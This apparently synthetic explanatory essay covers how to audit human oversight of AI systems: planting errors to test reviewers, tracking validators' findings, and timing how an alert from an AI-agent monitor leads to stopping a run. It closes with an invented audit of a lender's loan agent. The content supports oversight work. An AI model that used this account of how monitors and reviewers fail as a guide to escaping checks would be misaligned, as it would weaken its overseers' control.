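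An unfair test can also make good reviewers look bad. Dong and colleagues started with 34 falsified ratings and discarded eight, keeping only errors that an expert could verify from the video. For a loan file, two experienced officers could confirm that the error is visible in the documents the reviewer can open. If it isn't, the organisation has learned that the reviewer's screen needs changing, but it can't use that error to measure the reviewer's performance.

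Omissions are easy to forget when planning a test. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71 errors, and together they caught 93. The seven that all of them missed were passages Litvak had deleted. People may be better or worse at noticing omissions, but a test with only wrong figures would not show which. A lender could test for this by removing the page of a bank statement that shows a second loan.

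Reviewers who recognise a test may behave differently during it. Some of the airport test images look artificial, and *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, by Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, examines whether this makes the method less effective. Officers may also remember images they have seen. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, scores rose over the four years, but the researchers could not tell how much of the rise came from skill and how much from familiarity with the images. New cases and occasional surprise tests of a different kind help with both problems.

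Planting errors also changes the job being tested. It makes errors more common, which may keep reviewers alert and is one reason airports use false threats continuously. But a lender that plants errors for one week a year will learn only how reviewers perform that week. Telling reviewers immediately that an error was planted can also cause mistakes. Buser and colleagues warn that an officer who learns that a bag contains no false threat may wrongly assume it is safe.

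If a bonus depends on the catch rate alone, a reviewer can earn it by rejecting everything. The organisation should therefore mix in outputs known to be correct and count how many of them the reviewer overrides. The airport study had no usable data on false alarms, so its results cannot distinguish skill from caution.

### Did findings lead to changes?

Catch rate and precision measure case-level review. For system-level challenge, an auditor can use a change record that lists each finding, how serious it was, what managers did about it and when. Managers may have changed the system, restricted its use or overruled the finding. If they overruled it, the record should include the name of the person responsible and the reason. Much of this is established practice in banks. The FDIC tells its examiners to evaluate how managers respond to validation reports, including their plans and deadlines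 for fixing faults.

Averages can mislead here as well. A team that fixes 20 spelling mistakes within a day and leaves one dangerous fault open for a year has a median time to fix of a day or less. The auditor should look first at the oldest serious finding and ask what limits applied to the system while that finding was open.

It also helps to time each stage of the response separately. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring the delay from an agent's action to the alert, from the alert to a person's review, and from the review to the fix. In one incident they describe, OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began to look three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run. A faster monitor would have saved at most 15 minutes.

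Overruled findings deserve the same follow-up as overrides, because otherwise nobody will notice if managers are wrongly dismissing them. If managers overrule ten findings in a year and later events show that the validators were right about eight, the managers are poor judges of the validators' work.

An auditor could also plant faults at this level. Pistillo and colleagues suggest giving the people who authorise major decisions some deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents and counting how many they reject. A bank could give its validators an old version of a system with faults it has since discovered. Both tests are only suggestions. Each fault may take days to find, so a test could probably include only a few and would give a rough result.

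### An audit of a loan agent

Fernhill is an invented lender. Its AI agent collects documents, decides on personal loans of up to €15,000, and pays out approved loans after a four-hour hold. Five reviewers can reverse any decision before it takes effect, and three validators examine the agent as a whole. Fernhill's internal auditors first record who oversees what. Gaube and colleagues provide a template for this. Before the test, the risk committee chooses a minimum catch rate of 60% itself, because no supervisor has set one. It also values the harm to wrongly rejected applicants at €2,000.

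| Condition | Test | Status of the test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewers' incentives | Pay and reporting lines | Established for bank validators | Report to the risk department, but earn a bonus for clearing files quickly: fail |
| Reviewers' competence, wrong approvals | 60 planted errors | Proposal | 45 caught, a range of 63% to 84%: pass |
| Reviewers' competence, wrong rejections | 60 planted errors | Proposal | 21 caught, a range of 24% to 48%: fail |
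| Reviewers' override precision | A panel decides 200 overridden cases again | Tracking is established; the blind panel is a proposal | Right in 75 of 150 rejections (33% needed) and 46 of 50 approvals (67% needed): pass |
| Reviewers' influence | A drill to stop payments | Proposal | Payments stopped in six minutes; no penalty for two earlier stops: pass |
| Validators' incentives | Pay and reporting lines | Established | No stake in lending; pay depends on the quality of their work: pass |
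| Validators' competence | An old version with four known faults | Proposal | Three found: probably adequate |
| Validators' influence | Change record for one year | Established | 14 findings: nine fixed, two led to restrictions, two overruled with reasons, one open for seven months: fail |

The last line depends on the validators' open finding that the agent rejects too many self-employed applicants. The head of lending replied that the supplier would correct this in its next version, and Fernhill kept using the agent for all applicants. The reviewers had unknowingly collected evidence of the same fault. Of the 50 rejections they changed to approvals, 38 concerned self-employed people, but nobody had compared these overrides with the validators' finding.

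The auditors also ask why the reviewers catch so many more wrong approvals than wrong rejections. The reviewers' manager discusses every default with them, but they never hear about a good applicant they turned away. The bonus for speed gives them little reason to open a rejected applicant's payslip. The reviewers are nearly always right when they do reverse a rejection, so the auditors conclude that the problem is too few checks rather than poor judgement.

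The auditors conclude that the oversight is effective against wrong approvals and ineffective against wrong rejections. With only the overall catch rate of 55% for the planted errors, Fernhill might have sent all five reviewers on a training course. Fernhill may keep using the agent for salaried applicants, provided it ends the bonus for speed at once and tests the reviewers on 60 new wrong rejections within six months. Until the supplier fixes the fault, loan officers must decide self-employed applicants' cases themselves. If the head of lending refuses, the auditors will take the dispute to the board and enter the refusal in the change record.
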